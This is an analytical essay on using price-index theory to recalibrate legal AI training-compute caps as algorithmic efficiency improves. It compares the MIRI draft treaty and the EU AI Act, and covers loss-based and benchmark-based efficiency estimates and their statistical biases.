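# Index-Number Problems in Adjusting AI Training Caps for Algorithmic Efficiency

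## Why a training cap needs an index, and what a price index does

A training cap is a legal limit on the computation a developer may use to train one AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication, and the thresholds that governments and researchers have proposed range from about 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. A fixed cap allows better models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given performance with less computation. To keep limiting models to the same performance, a regulator needs an index number, the factor by which the computation required for that performance has fallen since the cap's first year. Statisticians have worked on the same kind of number for consumer prices for more than a century, and much of what they have learned is about how it can go wrong.

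No treaty or law appears to use an index of this kind for AI. Applying price theory to training computation is therefore an inference from two literatures that developed separately, and writers on AI have made the comparison only in passing.

### How a fixed cap loosens

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways to count the FLOP of a training run. One starts from the model:

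C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) active at each step, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about four more, which gives the six in the formula. A model with 20 billion parameters reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 8.3 trillion tokens. The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of training and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

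Scaling laws connect this count to performance, measured as loss, which is a model's average error in predicting held-out text. In experiments, loss falls along a smooth curve as training computation grows. Each curve applies to one training recipe, meaning the architecture, optimizer, settings and other choices that turn data and computation into a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to superhuman AI development, stresses in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that the laws assume fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, and that both are currently improving quickly.

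Write L_0(C) for the loss that C FLOP bought in the base year. If better recipes have made each FLOP worth E_t base-year FLOP by year t, then

L_t(C) = L_0(E_t × C)

and a developer who trains right at an unchanged cap K_0 gets the loss that would once have taken E_t × K_0 FLOP. The product E_t × C is the run's effective compute. At a threefold gain each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP performs after two years as a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP did at the start.

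*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates two meanings of algorithmic progress that the equation ties together: a fall in the computation needed for a fixed capability, and a rise in the capability that a fixed budget buys. An unadjusted cap allows the second. An index has to measure the first, which nobody can observe directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method to the Solow residual, the growth in output that growth in capital and labour does not explain, which economists use to estimate productivity growth. Researchers similarly attribute to algorithms any gain in capability that growth in training computation does not explain. An E_t estimated in this way would therefore also include the effects of better data and any errors in the FLOP count.

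### The cost of a fixed standard

The simplest consumer price index compares the cost of one basket of goods at two dates. If the basket cost 100 euros in the base year and costs 110 now, the index is 1.10, and a pension multiplied by 1.10 still buys the basket. But households do not keep buying the same basket. When beef becomes more expensive relative to chicken, they buy more chicken, so they need less than the full 10 per cent increase to live as well as before.

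The economist Alexander Konüs dealt with this in 1924 by fixing the standard of living and letting the basket change. His cost-of-living index compares the least spending that reaches a given standard at two sets of prices:

P_t(u) = c(p_t, u) / c(p_0, u)

where c(p, u) is the smallest outlay that reaches the standard u at prices p. For training, let F_t(y) be the least FLOP with which any recipe known in year t reaches performance y. The effective-compute index is then

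E_t(y) = F_0(y) / F_t(y)

The base year stands on top here because FLOP requirements fall where prices mostly rise, and an index above 1 should signal progress.

| Consumer prices | Training computation |
|---|---|
| Money spent | FLOP used |
| Goods the household chooses | Parameters, data and recipe the developer chooses |
| Prices in year t | Training methods known in year t |
| Standard of living, u | Performance, y |
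| Least spending that reaches u | Least FLOP that reaches y |
| A pension rises with the index | A cap falls as the index rises |

The recalibrated cap follows in one line:

K_t = K_0 / E_t

Suppose y* is the best performance that anyone could reach with K_0 FLOP in the base year, so that F_0(y*) = K_0. Dividing K_0 by E_t(y*) gives F_t(y*). The new cap is therefore the least computation now needed to reach the best performance that the old cap allowed in the base year.

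Adjusting a training cap closely resembles compiling price statistics, but the difficulties differ. Statisticians can't observe a household's standard of living, so they approximate Konüs's index from prices and purchases, which they can record. A regulator can test performance but can't look up the requirement F_t(y). It learns F_t(y) only for recipes that somebody has tried and disclosed, and companies keep their best recipes secret. If the base-year figure is sound, an index built from public models will therefore overstate the current requirement and understate the efficiency gain, leaving the cap looser than intended.

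A regulator can also measure performance in different ways, defining y as a loss or as a score on a weighted set of tasks. The resulting index may depend on the level of y chosen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* holds that algorithmic progress so far has favoured large training runs. If so, E_t differs between a cap of 10^22 FLOP and a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### What the formula does to a cap of 10^24 FLOP

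With a constant gain of g a year, E_t equals g^t. The table below applies this to a cap of 10^24 FLOP after two years. Its last column shows how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take to reach each cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, gives calculated times of 7.3 days for 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24 on these chips, and the column scales from those.

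| Efficiency gain per year | E after two years | Recalibrated cap (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1.57x | 2.5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 296 days |
| 3x | 9 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 6x | 36 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |
| 10x | 100 | 10^22 | 7 days |

After two years, the cap under an annual gain of 10x would be about one-fortieth of the cap under a gain of 1.57x. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year. At 60x, the cap would fall to 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP after two years, which the same 16 chips would reach in about five hours.

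Errors in counting FLOP look small beside this spread, but how small depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. A twofold discrepancy between counting methods equals about eighteen months of progress at 1.57x a year and less than four months at 10x. If progress is slow, a regulator's first annual adjustment to the cap could be smaller than the uncertainty in the FLOP count.

### Holding capability still

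The MIRI draft is a detailed proposal for a cap under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any run above 10^23 FLOP that continues the training of an existing model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and would be monitored. Developers could train freely below 10^22 FLOP.

MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system requires, and argues for a low limit for that reason. Scher and colleagues add that the limit is slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models of August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, partly to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. This buffer adjusts for progress in advance, but only for a limited time. The factor of three between DeepSeek-V3 and the cap lasts one year if algorithmic efficiency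 improves 3x a year, and about six months if it improves 10x a year. MIRI imagines one to two years passing before such an agreement takes effect, so on its own assumptions progress could use up the buffer before then.

After that, the draft relies on revising the thresholds. A technical body may propose new ones, and its director-general may impose them at once where delay would pose a security risk. Such an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The technical body may also test models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds need changing. These tests would show, year by year, what a model trained with 10^23 FLOP can do, much as a statistical office's price collectors track what goods cost. But the draft doesn't specify a level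 of performance to hold constant or a formula for turning test results into a cap.

The sample would also be biased. Monitored runs are allowed to use only approved techniques, and this restriction would keep their results from showing much progress. If a covert group found a more efficient training method, the least FLOP anyone knew how to use to reach a given capability would fall, but the official figure would not change.

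MIRI's main answer to efficiency gains is to prevent them. The draft restricts research that would greatly reduce the computation needed for general-purpose AI, along with work on more efficient chips and on training spread across many sites. The aim is to keep E_t near 1, so that dividing by it changes the cap little. Efficiency gains would make the agreement harder to enforce. The draft obliges states to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s into monitored facilities, and Scher and colleagues point out that at a gain of 3x a year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring falls threefold each year. The threshold would fall to fewer than two chips after two years and less than one after three. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, agrees that the threshold must come down if developers can train dangerous models beneath it, and expects control through computation to become infeasible if a single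 consumer graphics card is ever enough to train one.

Progress also arrives in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alone cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. An annual index would not reflect such a jump until its next publication. Even with research restrictions, the coalition would still need to measure progress. According to the draft, some progress is likely despite the bans, and without an estimate of E_t the coalition could not tell whether the bans were working.

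### Following the frontier

The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold to impose duties on developers rather than to prohibit training. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) note that the Act defines such capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. They infer that the law is aimed at whichever models are at the frontier at a given time.

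Article 51(3) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as possible reasons, but gives no formula and doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler suspect that the second example rests on a misunderstanding. Cheaper computation lets more developers cross the threshold, but a FLOP on a cheap chip contributes as much to training as a FLOP on an expensive one. By the same reasoning, E_t should not include chip prices.

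Erben and colleagues advise against using the threshold to track a fixed level of capability. They want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising it as training runs grow, currently by a factor of four to five a year. A review every six months would have to allow for a doubling in the size of runs. Their argument rests partly on workload, because their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007. They compare an automatic rule, such as a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known run, with reviews at set intervals, and lean towards continuous assessment by a specialised body.

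They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower number would cover many older models. They would rather use other regulatory tools to address the spread of capabilities to smaller training runs. But they acknowledge that if efficiency gains outpaced the growth of training runs, the threshold might have to come down, perhaps with a cut-off date to exempt older systems. They add that evidence on efficiency at the frontier is prohibitively expensive to obtain.

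Their rule for a frontier threshold can be written T_t = T_0 × G_t, where G_t is the growth of the largest training runs since the base year. If both rules start at 10^24 FLOP, after two years the frontier threshold would be between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while a cap recalibrated for a 3x annual efficiency gain would be 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, some 140 to 230 times lower. Poverty statistics make the same distinction. An absolute poverty line follows prices because it represents the cost of a fixed standard of living, while a relative line follows median income because it shows a household's place among others. Neither series can replace the other, and if a law requires a regulator to "update" a threshold without stating the threshold's purpose, it is unclear even whether the number should go up or down.

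Efficiency still matters under a frontier threshold. A developer with an unusually efficient training recipe can reach the leading group with less computation than its rivals and fall below a threshold set in FLOP. Identifying such a developer requires comparing developers within one year, whereas a cap meant to hold capability constant requires a comparison across years.

Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, so that it stays linked to a given capability, but also a reason to raise it, because they bring smaller companies and academics within reach of the rules. They also distinguish capability from risk, since a model of the same capability does less harm if society learns to defend itself. They conclude that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold need fall. That seems too strong, because they also accept that malicious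 actors may become more numerous and more able, which would require the threshold to fall faster. K_0 / E_t holds capability constant, and whoever adopts it has to decide separately whether constant capability is the right aim.

### Effective compute as a legal measure

Heim and Koessler also consider writing the law in terms of effective compute from the start. They define it as the increase in training computation that would have been needed to reach a given performance without algorithmic improvements, and stress that it is always relative to a reference, as in "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss". They rank it above raw training computation for how closely it tracks risk and how rarely it needs updating, but below it for ease of measurement and resistance to evasion.

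Heim and Koessler's objections are practical. Researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use, or whether to take it before or after the fine-tuning and prompting that raise a model's scores. Loss is easier to measure and changes smoothly with computation, but it is a weak guide to effects in the world. Task scores are a better guide but easier to manipulate. A developer can count FLOP in advance, whereas effective compute depends on how the finished model performs. Outside verification might also require a company to reveal its algorithmic progress. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now, but suggest that a standardised measure, perhaps built on "a nominal basket of benchmarks", could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

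Some of these objections are weaker against a published index, although the disagreement over what to measure is just as strong. Under K_t = K_0 / E_t, the regulator estimates efficiency once for the whole field and announces the cap. Each developer then counts ordinary FLOP before training starts and does not have to reveal its training recipe to the inspector. But because the same cap applies to everyone, a developer ahead of the average effectively gets a looser limit than one behind it.

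Companies have used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities, a task that tolerates more error. In 2023, Anthropic committed to an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI committed to one after any increase of more than twofold. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed for one for every sixfold increase. The companies measured effective compute themselves, which Heim and Koessler think is the best arrangement because their staff have the models and the tools.

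An error in the efficiency estimate matters little for such a trigger. Suppose the compute used in training runs grows fourfold a year. If efficiency improves 3x a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and a fourfold trigger fires about every seven months. If efficiency improves 10x a year, the trigger fires about every four and a half months. The wrong estimate therefore shifts a test by about ten weeks. In the recalibrated cap, the same error changes the legal limit after two years from 1.1 × 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP.

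An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a chapter on capability assessment, with a preliminary stage followed by a comprehensive one. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has chapters on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports instead.

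## Measuring efficiency by prediction loss

An effective-compute index needs a performance measure that works for both old and new models. Prediction loss has the longest usable record for language models, and researchers have used it to estimate how quickly the computation needed to reach a given performance falls. Their method grew out of work on image recognition, which used accuracy instead.

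### From one accuracy level to a fitted curve

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained later neural networks, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOP each one used to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1 per cent of the time. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many FLOP per pass. The computation needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months.

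This is the simplest case of F_0(y) / F_t(y), with y fixed at 79.1 per cent. Small choices of method changed the result considerably. AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x. Many newer models reached the target exactly when the training schedule cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the parameters. Smoothing that schedule often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, although the finished models performed about the same.

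The choice of accuracy level matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, counted only a model's single best guess and estimated that the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy to 5.4 months at 84 per cent and 0.67 months at 88 per cent. With more computation, an old design can reach an easy target, but it may need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard one. At a halving time of 0.67 months, the index would reach about 60 billion after two years, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to less than an H100 chip performs in a tenth of a second.

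Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted one statistical model to more than a hundred image classifiers, relating accuracy to computation, data and date. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

### A regression on language models

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to language, using loss instead of accuracy. They collected about 410 models from 226 papers. For 231 of the models, dated between 2012 and 2023, they had all the data they needed: the publication date, number of parameters, training data set size and perplexity on a standard test. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tests were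 WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank, but the two WikiText sets share the same test articles from Wikipedia, so the study used only two distinct sets of test text.

Ho and colleagues start from a scaling law for a fixed training recipe:

L = L_min + A / N^α + B / D^β

L_min is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other two terms are the errors due to having too few parameters (N) and too little data (D). To let recipes improve, Ho and colleagues replace N and D with effective quantities, defined in the same way as effective compute:

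N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference year, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates.

A regression finds the constants that best reproduce the recorded losses. With effective data substituted in, the last term becomes B × D^(−β) × e^(−b × t), where b is the rate at which this error falls each year if the amount of data stays the same. The growth rate of effective data is then a ratio:

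g_D = b / β

It compares what a year of progress buys with what more data buys. The parameter term works in the same way. Because training computation is about 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up, and the index and the halving time T follow:

g_C = g_N + g_D

E_t = e^(g_C × t)

T = ln 2 / g_C

With the published coefficients, g_D is 0.036 / 0.040, or 0.90 a year, and g_N is 0.004 / 0.068, or 0.06 a year. The sum, 0.96, implies a halving time of 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues also refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the data, which gave a median of 8.4 months and a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The division between parameters and data is unreliable, since neither yearly coefficient differs significantly from zero. But when one estimate is high, the other tends to be low, so the combined figure, which is the only one needed for a cap on total FLOP, is better determined.

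With a halving time of 8.4 months, E is 7.2 after two years, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP falls to about 1.4 × 10^23. The ends of the interval give caps of 2.5 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23. Sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach the lower cap and about seven and a half months to reach the higher one.

That interval assumes the chosen equation is right. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of it and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gives a similar median but a much wider interval.

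The definition of D also matters. A training cap counts every token processed, including repeats, whereas the main estimate counts each data set once. Ho and colleagues also ran the estimate with tokens processed, but they lacked the number of passes for around 90 models. The median halving time was 3.5 months when they left those models out and 9.1 months when they assumed a single pass for each. They consider the results broadly consistent because the intervals overlap. But a regulator has to publish one number, and the two medians give caps that differ by a factor of more than 18.

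| Estimate | Halving time in months (95% interval) | Cap of 10^24 FLOP after two years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 16 | 3.5 × 10^23 | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 9 (4–25) | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^22 to 5.1 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 to 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Ten best variants | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^19 to 3.9 × 10^23 |
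| Tokens processed, unknown cases left out | 3.5 (1.4–20.9) | 8.6 × 10^21 | 6.9 × 10^18 to 4.5 × 10^23 |
| Tokens processed, one pass assumed | 9.1 (4.8–16.9) | 1.6 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^23 |

The regression also assumes a single growth rate, which *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes as averaging over performance thresholds. When Ho and colleagues instead fixed the level of performance and looked for models that matched it with less compute, the halving time was 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM and 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2, two language models from 2019. They rely on the regression partly because few models match any given level.

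The rate is also an average over eleven years, and Ho and colleagues say their method isn't reliable for shorter periods. A regulator that used the rate to update its cap every year would be extrapolating an old trend, whereas a consumer price index records how prices have changed since the last edition. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000x, which Ho and colleagues do not observe directly in their data.

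### Developers who differ within a year

In this model, progress depends only on the date, so all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this is hard to believe because it means no company can have better algorithms than another company or a university. These differences would be harmless noise if they were unrelated to the size of training runs, but a developer typically learns how good its algorithms are from small experiments before deciding how much computation to use on them.

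Whitfill works through the consequences for the data term alone:

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − b × t − β × ε

Here ε is how much better a developer's recipe is than the average for its date. The data set does not record ε, so the regression omits it. If developers with better recipes also use more data, their low losses coincide with large values of D, and the regression attributes the effect of the recipe to the data. The estimate of β is then too high, and g_D, which is b / β, is too low. If developers with better recipes use less data, the estimate of β is too low and the regression overstates progress.

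Either pattern is plausible. Companies with the largest data sets may also have the best engineers, but a company whose recipe already puts it in the lead has less reason to pay for a bigger run. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and data-set sizes from Ho and colleagues, with true progress in data efficiency set at 45 per cent a year. The regression estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between recipe quality and data was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. If these are continuous growth rates and the cap follows data efficiency alone, the correct cap after two years would be 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but the regulator would set it at 7.2 × 10^23 using the first estimate or 1.6 × 10^23 using the second. Whitfill cautions against taking the exact sizes of the errors seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

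He also gives some evidence of the direction of the bias. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, β is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04. Since β is the denominator of the growth rate, a rough correction would make estimated progress about nine times slower. Applied to the whole index, this would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, and the cap would still be about 8 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. The factor of nine doesn't account for b, the numerator, which the same kind of bias would inflate.

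Whitfill acknowledges that the gap between the exponents could have other causes. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and suggested an explanation that doesn't require selection bias. About 80 per cent of their models with known training computation used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Within that range, a published scaling law with a high exponent and another with a low one have similar slopes, so it is hard to tell from the data which is right. But the two laws diverge again above 10^22 FLOP, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times higher than that.

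Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, replied in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter post for the research organisation Epoch AI. He concedes that the assumption of equal software quality is "clearly false" and calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold each year, because different methods and case studies support this. His best guess of 10x a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 50x, is higher than the 2024 estimate, but it concerns capability and includes training after the main run.

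The agreement between methods is weaker support than it seems. Ho notes that the estimates he compiled all come from observing existing models, and Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate of that kind. However, Ho also cites experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who found a total gain of about the same size, though only by extrapolating far beyond the scale they tested.

Whitfill's remedy is to assign computation or algorithms at random, or to find an outside event that changed how much computation developers used without changing their algorithms. He and Ho called for experiments in a November 2025 article collected in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

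A binding cap would probably make the statistical problem worse. Separating progress from scale requires models of different sizes from the same year. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum discussion of the computer-vision estimate, says that more models trained with unusual amounts of computation for their date would help substantially. Under a cap, the most ambitious developers would all train close to the limit. Much of the remaining variation would come from developers who chose to stay well below it, perhaps because their recipes were good enough.

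### Loss as a yardstick

Despite these problems, loss still has the practical advantages that Heim and Koessler saw in it. Because it changes smoothly, two models that give the same answers to a test can still differ measurably in loss. To measure it, a tester only has to run a finished model over a fixed text and record the probability it gives to each actual next word. Loss also stays informative for a long time. Hernandez and Brown point out that models reached human level on GLUE, a set of language tasks, in nine months, whereas researchers have reported perplexity on the same texts for more than a decade.

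Loss is also predictable. A developer can train a few small models with a new recipe, fit a curve and forecast the loss of a large run before paying for it. Hernandez and Brown suggest using such curves to estimate how much computation an old recipe would need to match a current model. A regulator could then estimate F_0(y) without an enormous training run on outdated methods, provided the curve holds at that scale.

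The main technical weakness of this measure is that small differences in loss correspond to large differences in computation. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, loss falls roughly as C^(−1/20), where C is computation, so doubling the computation lowers loss by only 3.4 per cent. A 1 per cent error in measured loss therefore causes an error of more than 20 per cent in the computation required.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can cause much larger errors than that. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 4,000 units. If the tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 4.0, and if another cuts it into 1,300, the same total gives 3.1. The second figure would look like a large improvement even though the model predicted the passage no better. Dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes avoids this, because that number is the same for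 every tokenizer. Ho and colleagues used loss per token and tested the effect by adding a term for vocabulary size, which changed the halving time only from 8.4 to 8.0 months. They suggest the change was small because most models tested on a given text used similar tokenizers. A regulator could not assume the same of current commercial models.

Other details of testing also affect measured progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent. They also report that undoing some formatting quirks in WikiText-103 lowered perplexity by about 10 per cent, and that the way testers split a long text into overlapping segments can change it by a similar amount. They argue that such differences can't explain a decline that continues year after year, which is reasonable for a long trend. But a single change in testing can distort an official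 index more, because the index compares only two dates. If a change in testing procedure between the base year and the present lowered perplexity by 10 per cent, the index would record an extra year of progress, and the cap would be too low by a factor of 2.7.

Models trained on different data must be compared on the same test text, because the loss a model reaches on its own training data depends partly on how predictable that data is. The choice of test text favours some training recipes over others. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training data, without increasing its total size, cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. If perplexity falls by 10 per cent a year, that cut equals between three and four years of progress. Some of the gain may reflect better data in general, but some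 comes from training on text that resembles the test, and a single score can't separate the two.

Progress may also differ from one text to another. A regression with a separate rate for each benchmark predicted left-out models as well as the main version, which used a single rate. Ho and colleagues preferred the single rate partly because it was easier to interpret. An official index would need a fixed collection of texts with a weight for each kind, and the weights would affect the cap.

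Prediction loss on even a well-chosen collection of text could fail to capture some of the improvements developers pay for. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, argues that the billions of dollars companies spend on expert-written data probably improve benchmark scores and practical applications, but not perplexity.

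## Measuring efficiency by a basket of capabilities

The alternative to measuring loss is to test what models can do. A capability basket is a weighted set of tasks on which two models must score equally to count as equivalent. Heim and Koessler's "nominal basket of benchmarks" would be one such basket. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

Statistical offices take the weights for a consumer price index from surveys of household spending. If households spend a quarter of the average budget on rent, rent gets a quarter of the weight. Training has no equivalent record, because a developer pays for one run and gets a model that can write code, answer biology questions and argue a case, and no share of the FLOP belongs to any one skill. The weights therefore have to come from outside the data, and nobody currently has the job of choosing them. Under the MIRI draft,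 that job would probably fall to the technical body that proposes new thresholds, and the United States and China might then dispute the weights as well as the cap. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that equal treatment matters for voters but that there is no prior reason to extend it to benchmark tasks, so equal weights are not a neutral default.

### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

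Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, meaning that the best models all score near the top. Models from different years have therefore rarely taken the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets around this with a method close to one used in educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The team collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairings, and fitted one formula to all of them:

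score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise around that point, and the S-shaped function σ flattens them towards 0 and 100 per cent.

Tests that models have in common make it possible to place the other tests on the same scale. If model A took an easy test and a medium one, and model B took the medium one and a hard one, their scores on the medium test show how far apart the models are. Their other scores then show how far apart the easy and hard tests are. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the recorded scores, without using dates or FLOP counts. To set the scale's zero and unit, the team gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense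 reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which the formula converts to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 per cent.

Giving each model a single number is a strong simplification. The team found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a visual one, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. As evidence for using a single number, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between categories. It also notes that data covering many years raise these figures, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Even a high correlation would not be enough for an efficiency index, because models can rank in the same order on coding and persuasion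 while the computation needed falls much faster for coding.

### From capability to computation

To turn capabilities into an efficiency estimate, the team assumed a straight-line relation with the logarithm of training computation F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with additional computation within one training recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation required to reach the same C falls by a factor of e^(Δb / k).

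The team estimated k from families of models that share a recipe but differ in size. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168, which means that doubling the computation adds about 0.12 units of capability. With k fixed, the team calculated b for the other models. Among the most capable models at each date it rose by 0.297 a year, excluding models distilled from others, that is, trained on another model's outputs. The yearly gain is then

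e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Estimates across the three families range from 1x to 50x a year. After two years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 2.8 × 10^22 at the central estimate, stay at 10^24 at the low end, and fall to 4 × 10^20 at the high end.

Most of this uncertainty comes from k, which enters the calculation twice. Because b is C minus k × ln F, the formula for the yearly gain can also be written as

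gain = e^(ΔC / k) / G

where ΔC is the yearly rise in frontier capability and G is the yearly growth factor of training computation. The numerator is how much more computation an unchanged recipe would have needed to produce the same rise. The team estimates that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, which at k = 0.168 would have taken 26 times more computation. Dividing 26 by the gain of 6x implies that computation actually grew about 4.5-fold, in line with the four- to fivefold growth that Erben and colleagues report. If k is 0.12 instead, the 26 becomes 98, and the estimated gain rises to more than 20x.

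| Models used to estimate k | k | Gain per year (95% interval) | Cap of 10^24 FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models with known computation | 0.22 | 2.7x (1.1–6.5) | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x (1–10) | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x (2–10) | 4 × 10^22 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x (7–50) | 2.5 × 10^21 |

The choice among three model families from one company therefore changes the cap by a factor of 25. The team is suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, which is well above earlier estimates, but found no strong reason to drop it.

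Estimating k within a family answers part of Whitfill's objection to the loss-based regression, since all the models in a family share one recipe. The table's first row doesn't use within-family estimates, so it has the bias he describes. Newer models tend to have both more computation and better recipes, which makes the estimate of progress too low, as the team expected. Following the best recipes instead of the most capable models would raise the central estimate to about 9x.

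The team also tried to observe the gain directly. Within narrow bands of capability, it looked for models that used less computation than any earlier model in the band. The yearly reduction ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of around 10x, but each band held only 6 to 12 models. Such small samples can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computation. Compounded naively over 12 months, that is a gain of 5^12, or 244 million, a year. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho gives a steadier estimate based on one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much computation as GPT-3 but scored far higher, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

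Direct observation has a theoretical advantage that these small samples obscure. The essay *General capability* objects that rates of change in capability scores aren't meaningful, because the scores lack equal intervals. This objection applies to the main estimate, which assumes that computation raises capability at the same rate k all along the scale, but not to the ratio F_0(y) / F_t(y), which depends only on whether two models have reached the same level. Konüs's cost-of-living index likewise requires only that a household can say which of two baskets it prefers.

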